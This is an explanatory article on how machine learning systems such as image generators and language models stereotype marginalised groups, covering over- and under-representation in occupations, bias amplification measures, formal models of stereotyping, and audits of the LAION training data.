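# Stereotyping in machine learning systems: over- and under-representation of marginalised groups, and gendered assistants

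## What it means for a machine learning system to stereotype

A machine learning system stereotypes when it tends to link members of a social group to particular traits, roles or behaviour. Such a system learns its task from examples, unlike an ordinary program, which follows rules that somebody wrote. People wrote, photographed or labelled most of these examples, which reflect their habits and beliefs. Language models (which write text), image generators (which make pictures from a written request) and digital assistants such as Siri and Alexa can all reproduce those beliefs, and sometimes exaggerate them. Researchers worry most about marginalised groups, which have less power or standing than others in their society.

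The standard demonstration is to ask an image generator for "a photo of a nurse" fifty times, then for "a photo of an engineer" fifty times. Both prompts are neutral, meaning that they name no gender, race or other group. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) describes an audit of this kind, with 50 images per profession from each model. Women made up 91.5% of the nurses and men 77.75% of the engineers. Other models gave starker results. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), all six models drew every nurse as a woman. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, found that 96–97% of the engineers drawn by four versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator, were men.

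These nurses and engineers are not real people who can be asked their gender, so the figures are for perceived gender, which an observer or a second program assigns from appearance. Gupta and Brown used DeepFace, a face-analysis program, and one of them checked 50 of its labels by eye and agreed with 48.

### From captions to pictures

Training data is the set of examples a system learns from. Early versions of Stable Diffusion learned from LAION-5B, a public collection of captioned web images. Versions 1.4 and 1.5 used its English part, about 2.3 billion image-caption pairs. A label is the text or category attached to an example, which in this case is the caption. In other datasets, paid workers choose labels from a fixed list. The categories and rules behind such a list make up a coding schema. A simple example is a gender field with two permitted values.

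During training, an image generator receives a captioned picture covered in random noise and estimates the noise. Training then slightly adjusts the program's internal numbers based on the size of the error. After a vast number of repetitions, the program can start from pure noise and remove it step by step until a picture that fits a caption remains. It receives the caption as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a word or image so that related items lie close together. If most pictures captioned "nurse" show women, the embedding for "nurse" makes the program more likely to generate women's faces.

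A user's request, the prompt, goes through the same conversion. "A photo of a nurse" leaves almost every detail open, including age, clothes, skin colour and gender, and the model fills them in from patterns in its training data. Different starting noise produces a different nurse, so auditors generate dozens or hundreds of images before they count anything.

Language models learn to predict the next word of a text instead of the noise in a picture, but they fill in missing details in the same way when someone asks for a story about an engineer and gives no name. Developers then usually add post-training, further training after the main run that shapes how the model behaves, for instance by rewarding some kinds of answer. Some products also use prompt revision, which automatically rewrites the user's request before the model acts on it. A skewed picture could come from any of these stages,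 and the picture alone doesn't show which. Outsiders could search Stable Diffusion's training images, but not the data used to train CLIP, the component that makes its embeddings, because CLIP's developer, OpenAI, has not published it. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, could not separate CLIP's share of the skew from the rest.

### Stereotyping and the harms next to it

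A stereotype is a generalised belief about the traits, roles or behaviour of members of a social group. A program's output is stereotyped if it looks like the work of someone who holds such a belief, whether or not the program itself believes anything.

A stereotype need not be hostile. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) also count positive and neutral generalisations, such as praise of some ethnic groups as "model minorities". They define a stereotyping statement as one that treats the members of a group as alike and as different from other people, and makes some characteristic a sign of truly belonging to the group. A single sentence can do all of this, as in their example "gay men are not very masculine". A single picture usually can't, so a stereotype that nurses are women would show up only across many pictures of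 nurses.

The usual terms for this harm come from a distinction that the researcher Kate Crawford presented in a 2017 keynote (Gizmodo, 2017). Allocative harm is an unfair distribution of resources or opportunities, as when a hiring tool ranks men's résumés above women's. Representational harm is damage to a group's image and standing, apart from any decision about jobs, loans or services. It can contribute to allocative harm when distorted portrayals pass into systems that make decisions about people, as *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) describes.

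How much of this happens is an empirical question, but the answer depends partly on definitions. Corvi and colleagues separate what a system does from its effects in the world, which adds clarity. But they also count the entrenchment of a harmful social hierarchy as an effect that occurs as soon as the output appears, before it has changed anyone's mind. A sceptic who wants to see changed beliefs or behaviour will think this settles part of the question by definition.

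*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) is the most useful overview of the area. It reviews 172 articles and frameworks and sorts the harms into five families: representational harms, allocative harms, worse performance for some groups, harm between people such as harassment, and damage to society at large. Much of its wording on representational harms comes from *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a study of programs that tag images. The review records what researchers had described by mid-2022 but doesn't measure how common each harm is.

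Shelby and colleagues write that stereotyping enters a system through its data, its coding schema and its designers' choices. The nurse pictures are an example of stereotyping in data, and a form that accepts only "male" or "female" is an example in a schema. The obvious example in design is the gendered assistant, a digital assistant given a gender through its name, voice, appearance or manner.

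They also observe that stereotyping often reflects repeated over- and under-representation, and they again use the example of the digital assistant, in which they see beliefs about women's submissiveness. The example fits a little awkwardly because an auditor can't measure over-representation in one product with one voice. It appears only across products, if many assistants speak as women while few machines in commanding roles do.

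Three neighbouring harms are easy to confuse with stereotyping, and the same taxonomy has a case of each:

- **Demeaning** lowers a group's standing. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found in 2013 that online searches for first names common among Black Americans brought up advertisements containing the word "arrest" more often than searches for names common among white Americans.
- **Erasure** leaves a group out. A woman planning to marry her female partner searched for lesbian weddings and kept getting pictures of straight ones.
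- **Denial of self-identification** takes the naming away from the person. Image classifiers that recognise two genders put a non-binary person into one of them, whatever that person would have said.

Erasure is the harm closest to stereotyping. Shelby and colleagues treat it as the extreme of under-representation, so the difference between the two harms is partly one of degree. In the audit where 91.5% of nurses were women, male nurses were scarce. The six models in *Beyond the Prompt* produced none, so the same pictures both stereotyped nurses as female and erased male nurses. Men are not a marginalised group in most societies, but a group can still be absent from one role. Corvi and colleagues instead say that an output erases when it presents a range of groups as simpler than it is, and their example is a flat denial that bisexuality is real. Counting mentions would not detect this kind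 of erasure, because the denial names the group it erases.

Most of the image counts above and below sort faces only into men and women, which leaves out non-binary people. Seshadri and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that guessing a non-binary identity from a face would risk misrepresenting people in another way.

### Over-represented compared with what?

A group is over-represented when it appears more often, overall or in a given role, than a stated reference share, and under-represented when it appears less often. Three common reference shares are an equal split, the group's share in the real world, and its share in the training data.

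Suppose an image generator returns 20 women in every 100 pictures of engineers. We can compare that share with the share of women among real engineers or among the engineers pictured in the training data. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the percentage of women in each occupation, most recently for 2025. To measure the training data, Seshadri and colleagues searched LAION for captions that mention an occupation, sampled 500 of the matching images, and classified the people in them.

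| Reference share | Women among engineers | An output of 20% women is |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 50% | 30 points too low |
| US workforce, all architecture and engineering jobs | 19.3% | about right |
| US workforce, mechanical engineers only | 11.2% | 9 points too high |
| Training images, any caption with "engineer" | 25% | 5 points too low |
| Training images, captions that give no gender | 10% | 10 points too high |

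(The 25% comes from the paper's opening example. Its full list of occupations gives 20.6%, which would make the output about right again.)

The gap between the last two rows comes from how people write captions. People tend to name a trait only when it is unexpected, as in "female mechanic", which linguists call markedness. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) uses the same contrast between marked groups and unmarked defaults to test language models. In LAION, 68% of the pictures of female mechanics had a caption that gave the gender, compared with 30% of the pictures of male mechanics. A neutral prompt resembles the captions that give no gender, and women are rarer in the pictures with those captions, so the 10% is probably the fairer comparison.

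This matters for claims of bias amplification, a larger skew in a model's output than in the data it learned from. Seshadri and colleagues compute it for each occupation as

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images. For the imaginary engineers, with T at 25, A is 30 − 25 = 5, and the model amplifies. With T at 10, A is 30 − 40 = −10, and the same pictures count as a reduction. Averaged over occupations, the measured amplification in Stable Diffusion 1.4 fell from 12.57 points to 4.35 when the researchers compared the output only with captions that gave no gender and resembled the prompts. When they used the training captions themselves as prompts, it fell to 0.68.

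The researchers excluded from their average any occupation that switched from mostly female in the training images to mostly male in the generated ones, or the reverse, because their formula measures distance from an even split and ignores direction. One such occupation was "supervisor", where women made up 65% of the training images but at most 21% of the generated ones under every prompt tried. That change is larger than most of those included in the average, so the average alone doesn't show that the model simply copies its data.

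Using real-world shares as the reference also involves choices. Gupta and Brown needed a figure for "cleaner" and found that women are about 29% of janitors and building cleaners but about 89% of maids and housekeepers. They settled on 46%, with a warning. The choice of reference can also reverse a conclusion. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, concludes that image models amplify stereotypes relative to labour statistics. The study's figures support this for typically male jobs, where 93.0% of the images showed men, against a US workforce average of 81.1%. They contradict it for typically female jobs, where men made up 22.5% of the images and 17.0% of the workforce. Those images are heavily skewed towards women compared with an equal split, but show slightly too few women compared with the workforce.

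A group's share of a model's output can be compared with three references. Comparing it with the group's share of the training data shows whether the model reproduces its data. Comparing it with the group's share of the workforce shows how well the data and model together match the world. An equal split is a standard rather than a description, so someone has to argue for it, and part of that argument is over whether an accurate portrayal can still do harm.

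### Crowded into one role, missing from another

Counting one occupation at a time hides how a surplus of women in one role and a shortage in another can reinforce the same stereotype. At the rates found in the audit of four models, a user who asked for pictures of 100 nurses and 100 engineers would get about 114 women, 92 of them nurses and 22 engineers. Women would be slightly over-represented overall, but someone who knew only these pictures and guessed that a woman picked from them at random was a nurse would be right about 80% of the time.

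The pattern also appears in text, in roles that differ by power as well as by job. For *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024), Shieh, Vassel and colleagues collected 500,000 short texts from five 2023 language models, including ChatGPT and Claude 2.0, using prompts that named no race, gender or sexual orientation. Half the prompts paired a dominant character with a subordinate one, such as a doctor treating a patient. The researchers inferred the characters' gender from pronouns and titles, and estimated their race from first names, using records of how voters with each name identify their race.

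Characters from minority groups were often missing, and when they appeared, they tended to be the one who needed help. The researchers estimated that members of these groups were hundreds to thousands of times more likely to encounter a subordinate portrayal of their own identity than an empowering one. Names are only a rough guide to race, so the exact ratios are somewhat uncertain, but it is clear enough that subordinate portrayals were more common.

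Under-representation doesn't always match a stereotype. Across ten occupations in which mostly women work, or which people associate with women, 57.6% of Gupta and Brown's images showed men. Women hold 82% of social work jobs in the US figures the study used, but made up 22% of the social workers in images from one version of Stable Diffusion. For that job, the images badly under-represented women and contradicted the stereotype that social workers are women.

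## How skewed representation becomes a stereotype: formal models and the dispute over accuracy

A skewed set of pictures becomes a stereotype when a person or program generalises from it. In economics, *Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2016) gives one formal account of that step. It builds on an idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that people picture a group by the traits that set it apart, even when most of its members lack them. A familiar American example is the stereotype that Florida residents are elderly. Only about 17% of them are, and the largest share are aged 19 to 44. People think of old age because Florida differs most from the rest of the country in its share of elderly residents.

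### Exaggerating a real difference

Abbasi, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in representation*, brought this "representativeness" model into machine learning. It first asks how much more common a trait t is inside a group G than outside it:

R = Pr(t|G) / Pr(t|not G)

Here Pr(t|G) is the share of the group that has the trait. The perceived share is then proportional to

Pr(t|G) × R^ρ

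where ρ (rho) sets the strength of the stereotyping. At ρ = 0 people see the true shares. Suppose 10% of a group has some trait, compared with 1% of everyone else:

| | Has the trait | Lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| True share of the group | 10% | 90% |
| Share of everyone else | 1% | 99% |
| R | 10 | 0.91 |
| Perceived share of the group, ρ = 1 | 55% | 45% |
| Perceived share of the group, ρ = 2 | 93% | 7% |

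(For ρ = 1, the two products are 0.1 × 10 = 1 and 0.9 × 0.91 = 0.82, and 1 is 55% of their sum.)

The stereotype depends heavily on the comparison group. If 2% of everyone else had the trait instead of 1%, the perceived share at ρ = 1 would be 38%, and if 10% had it, there would be no distortion. Bordalo and colleagues point out that the Irish seem red-haired compared with other Europeans, but that "Catholic" is a more plausible stereotype when they are compared with the Scots, because the two groups differ most in religion.

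R rises when a group appears more often in a role or when everyone else appears in it less often, so both over- and under-representation affect it. In the audit of four image models, about 80% of the women drawn as nurses or engineers were nurses, compared with 10% of the men. A viewer who stereotyped from those pictures with ρ = 1 would believe that 99% of the women were nurses.

To test the idea, Bordalo and colleagues showed 301 participants a group of 25 cartoon girls beside 25 cartoon boys for 15 seconds. Thirteen girls wore purple shirts and 12 wore green. Some participants saw boys with the same mix. Others saw boys wearing blue instead of green, which made green distinctive of the girls and blue distinctive of the boys. The share of answers that named the rarer colour as the more common one was 46% in this second condition, compared with 35% in the first, although the girls' shirts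 were the same in both. The effect was less reliable in a second set of experiments, on traits with a natural order, where results went in the predicted direction in only three of five samples.

The results were clearer for real groups. In two datasets on American political opinion, people overstated the gap between the average conservative and liberal positions in 109 of 111 comparisons. For example, conservatives rated the moral relevance of whether someone had cared for the weak at an average of 4.21 out of 6, while people guessed 3.15. Psychologists say such beliefs contain a "kernel of truth" because people are right about the direction of the difference but wrong about its size.

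Language models do something similar. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, put questions from one of these surveys to six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, and estimated how much each exaggerated the difference between the two US parties. On their scale, where 0 is accurate, people scored 0.44 and the models between 0.59 and 1.66, though scores varied widely from question to question and all six models are now old. The survey is also an imperfect test of stereotyping because it compares where people place a party with the average opinion of that party's supporters. A party can be more extreme than its supporters, so some of the gap may be accurate. Bordalo and colleagues' other dataset avoids this problem because its questions are about a "typical" liberal or conservative.

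The representativeness model explains how stereotypes exaggerate real differences between groups, but little else. If two groups have a trait equally often, R is 1 and no stereotype can form, so the model can't account for stereotypes that began as propaganda or invention. It also leaves out the effect of repetition. People easily recall what they have seen often, whether or not it is distinctive, but Bordalo and colleagues set aside a full account of this effect. This gap matters when applying the model to image generators, which can produce the same kind of nurse over and over.

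### Pulling everyone towards one case

Abbasi and colleagues add a second model, in which one member stands for the whole group. They describe each person as a point p, a list of features such as test scores, and pick one member c as the exemplar. Stereotyping moves the rest of the group towards c:

p' = (1 − α)p + αc

At α = 0 no one's representation changes, and at α = 1 everyone in the group looks identical to the exemplar. If three people in the group score 40, 60 and 80 and the exemplar is the person who scored 40, then α = 0.5 changes their scores to 40, 50 and 60. The average drops by 10 points and the spread halves. People outside the group keep their real scores.

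A program trained on such data learns from people who look more alike, and in this example worse, than they are. Abbasi and colleagues demonstrated this with a regression, a method that predicts a number from a person's features. They generated 2,000 imaginary people, took the one with the lowest outcome as the exemplar, and gradually raised α for the disadvantaged group. Predictions for that group fell in a straight line. The weights that the regression gave to each feature barely changed, because the researchers had recalculated the outcomes from the shifted features. Someone who inspected only the weights would therefore have found nothing wrong. (If the recorded outcomes stay true and only a feature shifts, the weights change as well.)

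For classifiers, which sort people into categories, the researchers used the representativeness model instead. In a second imaginary dataset, "good at maths" was more common among Asian job applicants than others. As the researchers raised ρ from 1 to 10, the classifier picked more Asian applicants for interview, while the number of other applicants it picked stayed the same. This flattering stereotype helps the people it describes, at least at this stage, but the selection still rests on a skill that some of them don't have.

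All of this data is synthetic, and the researchers built the stereotype into it. The tests show what would follow if data were distorted in this way, but not how often real data is distorted like this. Abbasi and colleagues also note that nobody had checked their exemplar model against how people think.

Undoing the distortion requires knowing what the group looked like beforehand, which no dataset records. Abbasi and colleagues therefore assume that the groups were alike before the distortion, a view they call "We're All Equal". They treat the majority's data as undistorted, look for the smallest α or ρ that would explain how the minority's data differs from it, and reverse that amount. On the synthetic data, this removed much of the damage. It failed where stereotyping had reduced the share of people without the trait to zero, because nothing remained to recover.

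The assumption fails whenever groups really differ. The researchers give height as a counterexample, since women are shorter than men on average. If applied to the trait in the table above, the repair would treat the 10% as an exaggeration of a true figure near 1%, even if 10% were correct.

The repair is also hard to reconcile with the representativeness model, in which stereotyping only exaggerates real differences. If two groups were within 10% of each other on every trait, stereotyping could produce a tenfold gap under Abbasi and colleagues' formula only with a ρ of about 11, yet a ρ of 2 is already enough to turn 10% into 93%. A tenfold gap is more likely to come from a real difference, or from some other fault in how people collected the data.

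### How 70:30 becomes 100:0

A program can exaggerate a skew without anything resembling human memory. Suppose 70% of the people pictured with some caption are women and 30% are men, and a model has learned these proportions exactly. If it always picks the more likely option, a hundred requests produce a hundred women. If it instead chooses at random each time, with a 70% chance of a woman, they produce about 70.

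Dong, Schein and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction*, proved a general version of this for programs that assign people to categories. The program puts everyone in the largest group if the available information doesn't help predict a person's category, and there is no distortion if the information fully determines it. In between, the distortion can be as large as the program's average error but no larger. This holds even if the program's probabilities are right on average, so better calibration alone doesn't remove the problem.

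Their real-world case was a commercial file of American voters, whose vendor guesses race from details such as name and address. In North Carolina, the file labelled 28.2% fewer voters as Black than had described themselves as Black when registering. Assigning each voter the most likely race accounted for 11.9 percentage points of the shortfall, and errors in the underlying probabilities accounted for the other 16.3. Drawing each voter's label at random according to those probabilities removed the first part of the shortfall, but reduced the share of voters labelled correctly from 84.4% to 77.6%. Choosing all the labels together, so that the totals matched the probabilities, labelled 84.1% correctly.

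Sampling doesn't cause that loss of accuracy when the prompt is neutral, because an imaginary nurse has no correct gender, whereas a voter has a race that a label can get wrong. The usual argument for choosing the likeliest answer is therefore weak for neutral prompts.

How close real systems come to 100:0 depends partly on their settings. Most language models choose each word by sampling, and a setting called temperature (T) controls how strongly they favour likely words. The model raises each word's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. A 70:30 split between two words is unchanged when T = 1, becomes about 84:16 when T = 0.5, and approaches 100:0 as T approaches zero.

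Newer diffusion language models, which fill in blanks across a whole text instead of writing from left to right, can lose the proportions even at T = 1. Che, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Unmasked?*, studied one called LLaDA. By default, it drafts a word for every blank and keeps the drafts with the highest probability, so an unlikely "she" is less likely to be kept. Before writing a story about a manager, LLaDA gave a 66% probability to the manager being a woman, but the manager was a woman in only 21% of its finished stories. Favouring the more likely word can't by itself turn a majority into a minority. Che and colleagues also found that LLaDA tended to write context that leaned male before it reached the first pronoun, and by then "he" had become more likely.

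Image generators have a guidance setting that controls how strongly the prompt influences the image. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (2026) reports that the share of women shown in an occupation changes with this setting, and that some occupations become extremely skewed even at recommended values. Post-training can also narrow the range of a language model's answers, and work cited in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that raising the temperature can't restore the variety lost in training.

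But collapse isn't inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models, on some datasets, are more varied than the text they should match. The 70:30 argument describes a risk, and each system needs to be measured separately. *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017) did this for one program and found that men were 40% of the people serving in the training images and 12% in the program's predictions.

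### Is an accurate portrayal enough?

Each of these models treats a stereotype as an error, a departure from a true 10% or from a 70:30 split in the data. Accuracy then seems the obvious standard for a portrayal. It is useful because anyone can check a claim about engineers against published figures. It is also demanding enough that the versions of Stable Diffusion that drew almost every engineer as a man fail it badly.

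Requiring accuracy also guards against overcorrection. *VMDT* (2025), a set of tests for video models, penalises systems for "overkill fairness", such as showing a female pope. *Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins* (2025) proposes requiring accuracy on factual questions and fairness between groups on subjective ones. It also proves mathematically that the two goals trade off against each other.

Psychological research also suggests that people's beliefs about groups are often more accurate than the word "stereotype" implies. Bordalo and colleagues report that many studies of race and gender found roughly accurate beliefs, while others found that people exaggerated or underestimated real differences. The evidence of exaggeration is stronger for age and politics. Bordalo and colleagues quote the psychologist David Schneider's conclusion that "some stereotypes held by some people for some groups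 are sometimes accurate".

Even a correct belief about averages is a poor guide to individuals. On the maths section of the 2013 SAT, a US university admissions test, men averaged 531 out of 800 and women 499, and the two distributions were very similar. But men were twice as likely to get a perfect score, and Bordalo and colleagues suggest that this small, distinctive group shapes the stereotype that men are better at maths. In experiments they cite, both men and women underestimated women's ability at simple maths tasks, even after the researchers accounted for past performance.

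In *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, Engelmann and Susser (2026) argue that accuracy is the wrong standard altogether. One of their objections is that social groups have no fixed referent, meaning no settled reality to compare a portrayal with, because members disagree about what defines their group, its boundaries are blurry, and its customs change. This objection is persuasive for a request like "a traditional wedding", but much weaker for the share of women among engineers, where the main difficulty is choosing between published figures.

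A related objection is that nobody has clear authority to say what represents a group accurately. Developers can consult the group's members, but a company may still control whom it invites, what they discuss and whether their answers change anything. Common training methods also average people's judgements into a single score, which hides the disagreements that consultation was meant to reveal.

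Their most important objection is that an accurate portrayal can still lower a group's standing. They use the scholar Safiya Noble's finding that image searches for "doctor" returned mostly men and searches for "nurse" mostly women. This was more or less true of US doctors and nurses at the time, and in Engelmann and Susser's view it arguably reinforced the association of women with lower-status work. (The example also weakens their point about referents, since they rely on employment patterns to call the results accurate.)

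The representativeness model gives this objection some support. In the worked example, viewers with ρ = 1 who saw an accurate set of pictures would still believe that 55% of the group had the trait, when the true figure is 10%. They would reach the true figure only if the pictures showed the trait in about 3% of the group. In this model, an inaccurate portrayal could therefore produce more accurate beliefs. But nobody knows ρ for people looking at generated pictures. If it is close to zero, as the studies that found accurate beliefs about gender might suggest, the same correction would mislead them.

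### Equal standing as the test

Engelmann and Susser propose replacing accuracy with the political philosopher Nancy Fraser's standard of "parity of participation", which holds that society should be arranged so that all adults can deal with one another as peers. This requires that everyone have enough material resources to take part, and that established cultural norms not systematically devalue some kinds of people. On this view, a portrayal is unjust if it helps keep a group in a lower position.

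Parity can be used to distinguish cases that accuracy can't. A picture that gets a wedding garment wrong is inaccurate but may not affect anyone's standing, while a series of accurate pictures might. Parity also gives a reason to reject some complaints. If white supremacists say that living alongside other races damages their self-esteem, their claim fails the test because satisfying it would subordinate other people.

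Parity's weakness is that it doesn't tell a developer how many of 100 engineers should be women. Accuracy points to the workforce figure, and an equal split gives 50. Engelmann and Susser quote Fraser as accepting that parity "cannot be calculated by an algorithmic metric or method", and they conclude that people must settle such questions through public debate. But this brings back the problem of authority, because someone still has to organise the debate, choose who speaks and decide when it is over.

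Researchers could measure parts of it, for example by testing whether people who have seen certain pictures then judge women less competent. The results would be evidence about parity, but people could still disagree about which effects matter and how large they must be. Engelmann and Susser also acknowledge that deliberately inaccurate output may make a system somewhat less reliable and less trusted, and that there are reasonable arguments against producing such output.

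Accuracy seems the better standard when a user asks a factual question or requests a real historical figure. A neutral prompt is harder to judge, because no single picture of an imaginary engineer is false. For such prompts, *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) proposes that the developer state in advance which mix of people the pictures should show and measure how closely the output matches it. The paper demonstrates the method with a target of equal shares for each category, and acknowledges that it wouldn't stop a developer from choosing a biased target.

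## What audits of training data show

A developer who wants to change the skew in a model's pictures needs to know where it comes from. Training data is the obvious place to look, and for a few public datasets researchers can count who appears in them and which words accompany each person.

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) audited a whole dataset of web images. LAION-400M lists the web addresses and captions of 400 million images. It is a smaller relative of LAION-5B, which was used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion. Some of the addresses had stopped working by the time the researchers downloaded their copy in September 2022, so they had about 376 million images with captions.

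### Labelling 200 million people

An object-detection program drew a box around each person it detected, producing 276.8 million boxes. The researchers discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels become unreliable below that size. That left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.

There were too many boxes to label by hand, so the researchers used three AI models to sort a sample of 3 million into "female", "male", "mixed" and "unclear". They picked 100,000 boxes to which all three models gave the same label (for some "mixed" boxes, two out of three was enough), trained a classifier on most of them, and ran it on the whole dataset. They built a similar classifier for seven categories of race and ethnicity, using training examples found by searching captions for related countries and terms. Both classifiers label people by appearance alone, and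 many researchers dispute the categories.

Two people then labelled 648 images as a check. They and the classifier never confused men with women, although the classifier sometimes guessed a gender from clothing when the people thought it unclear. Agreement on race was weaker. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.638 between the classifier and the two people, and was 0.654 between the two people themselves. People often disagree about race, and the classifier was about as reliable as a third person would have been.

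About 42% of the boxes drawn around people showed men and 35% showed women. Excluding mixed and unclear boxes, women made up about 45%. This imbalance is far too small to explain why image generators draw almost every engineer as a man, so the words paired with images of each group must matter more than the totals. White people appeared in about 28% of the boxes, roughly four times as many as Black people, the next largest group. More than half the boxes had no clear race label.

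The researchers searched the captions for 63 words related to crime, then compared each group's share of the matching images with its usual share. A group with a usual share of 4% that made up 6% of the matching images would score +50%.

| Perceived group | Change in share when the caption has a crime word |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
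| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

People perceived as Middle Eastern were therefore about three times as common in these images as in the rest of the dataset. A crime word in a caption doesn't mean the person pictured committed a crime, since they could be a victim, a lawyer or an actor. The way the researchers found examples for the race classifier may also have inflated the figure. If captions that name Middle Eastern countries often come from news reports about conflict, the classifier may have learned to associate the Middle Eastern category with such pictures. But a model trained on these captions would be exposed to the same associations, whatever their cause.

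Among captions with a positive or negative tone, 21% were negative for images of women, 33% for images of men, and 40% for images of people perceived as Middle Eastern. The gender results partly contradict the common worry that women are portrayed worse than men.

Girrbach and colleagues also had a model describe each person, then looked for topics that were unusually common in the descriptions of each group. These included firearms and the military for Middle Eastern men, and markets and food for Southeast Asian people. For white people, they included general topics such as ageing, pregnancy and flowers, which the researchers take as a sign that white people are the default in the dataset.

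### Do the counts predict what models do?

Models may not learn a skew found in their training data. To test whether they do, Girrbach and colleagues took a few thousand words for roles and traits, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they took the images that had it in their captions and showed only women or only men, and calculated the share that showed women. They then measured how strongly models trained on this or similar data associated each word with women rather than men.

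One of these models was CLIP, which gives pictures and text embeddings in a shared space, so that a picture lies close to a caption that fits it. The researchers used open versions trained on LAION-400M itself. For each word, they calculated

d = (F − M) / s

where F is the word's average similarity to a set of pictures of women, M its average similarity to a set of pictures of men, and s the standard deviation of its similarity across all the pictures. A positive d means that the word lies closer to women. For Stable Diffusion, they generated pictures for each word until they had 100 that showed one person of clear gender (or had made 500 attempts), and calculated the share of women.

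How often a word appears with women or men predicts roughly 60 to 70% of the variation in gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion. R², the fraction of the variation between words that a straight line accounts for, was between 0.57 and 0.71 for CLIP, depending on the test pictures. It was 0.64 for Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4.

The researchers suggest several explanations for the rest. Some associations may be indirect, because a word that rarely appears with women may often appear with other words that frequently do. The training method may also matter, or the models may amplify the skew. The relationship could also be curved, but fitting curves instead of straight lines raised R² by only one to three percentage points.

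Some of the gap is probably measurement error. Using a different set of test pictures changed R² for the same CLIP model by up to 14 points. With 100 generated pictures per word, the measured share of women can easily be off by 10 points.

The result is a correlation across words and does not prove that the data caused the bias. Counts from LAION-400M predicted Stable Diffusion's bias about as well as that of models trained on LAION-400M, even though Stable Diffusion learned from parts of LAION-5B instead and relies on OpenAI's original CLIP, whose training data is secret. Counts from any large collection of web images might have worked nearly as well, because the same society produced them all. A stronger test would be to train one model on the original data and another on a rebalanced copy, then compare them.

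The same test for race was inconclusive because too few captions paired any given word with people who weren't white. This study therefore can't show how much of the dataset's crime-word pattern appears in the models.

### When output is more skewed than data

A high R² doesn't rule out bias amplification. If women were 40%, 50% and 60% of the training images for three words, and 30%, 50% and 70% of the output, a straight line would fit perfectly even though the model had doubled each skew. Detecting amplification requires comparing the sizes of the two skews, for example with |G − 50| − |T − 50|, where G and T are the percentages of women in the generated and training images.

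The idea that a program can amplify bias in its training data goes back to *Men Also Like Shopping*, which tested programs that label what is happening in a photograph and who is doing it. Men were 33% of the people cooking in the training images but only 16% in the predictions for new images. Women's share therefore rose from 67% to 84%, an amplification of 17 points away from an even split.

Cooking was an extreme case. Amplification averaged 5 points across 212 activities, and fewer than half of them showed any. The average rose to 7.2 points for activities in which one gender already made up more than 70% of the people in the data. A program that favours the more likely answer when a photograph is ambiguous would produce this pattern.

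Stable Diffusion seemed to do much worse, with an average amplification of 12.57 points across 62 occupations. Seshadri and colleagues traced most of this to markedness, meaning that captions are more likely to state a person's gender when it is unexpected for the job.

A hypothetical example shows how this can look like amplification. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pictures of mechanics, of whom 100 are women and 900 are men. If captions give the gender for 68% of the women and 30% of the men, as in LAION, then 32 pictures of women and 630 of men have captions that omit it. Women make up 10% of the full dataset but about 5% of the pictures with these captions. A model that matches the second proportion when asked for "a mechanic" will draw about 5% women, and an auditor who compares this with the full dataset will report about 5 percentage points of amplification.

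Seshadri and colleagues removed this effect by comparing the output only with captions that gave no gender. Captions also differ from prompts in other ways. A caption with the word "president" may describe the head of a company or a basketball team, whereas Stable Diffusion tended to draw a national leader when prompted with the word. The researchers therefore also tried using the 500 captions for each occupation whose embeddings were closest to the prompt's.

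| Training captions used for the comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Any that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Those that give no gender | 8.66 |
| The 500 closest to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 |

The remaining amplification depended heavily on the prompt. With both restrictions, it was 1.11 points for prompts beginning "A photo of the face of" and naming an occupation, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but 8.72 points for those beginning "A portrait photo of". Matching the captions therefore explains nearly all of the apparent amplification for the first prompt but only about half for the second.

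Amplification was lowest in the study, at 0.68 points, when the researchers used training captions as prompts. That figure is misleadingly low because about 60% of those captions gave the person's gender, and the model nearly always matched it. For captions that gave no gender, amplification was 2.05 points.

These results indicate that the model is mostly not the source of the skew, but the skew can still do harm. Most people who want a picture of an engineer don't word their prompts like web captions. In the paper's opening example, women are 25% of the engineers in the training images but only 10% of those generated from a neutral prompt. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting the training captions to resemble the prompts people use, which might narrow this gap.

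Another way to isolate the model's contribution is to study image generators that take no text prompt. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, trained such generators on photographs of celebrities and of clothes. For clear-cut attributes, the share of generated images with the attribute differed from the share in the training data by less than 1 percentage point on average. For attributes that come in degrees, the average difference was 3 to 5 percentage points, but it was sensitive to the classifier's threshold for counting an attribute as present. A small change in the images can move many borderline cases across that threshold, which is a problem for any audit that relies on automatic labels.

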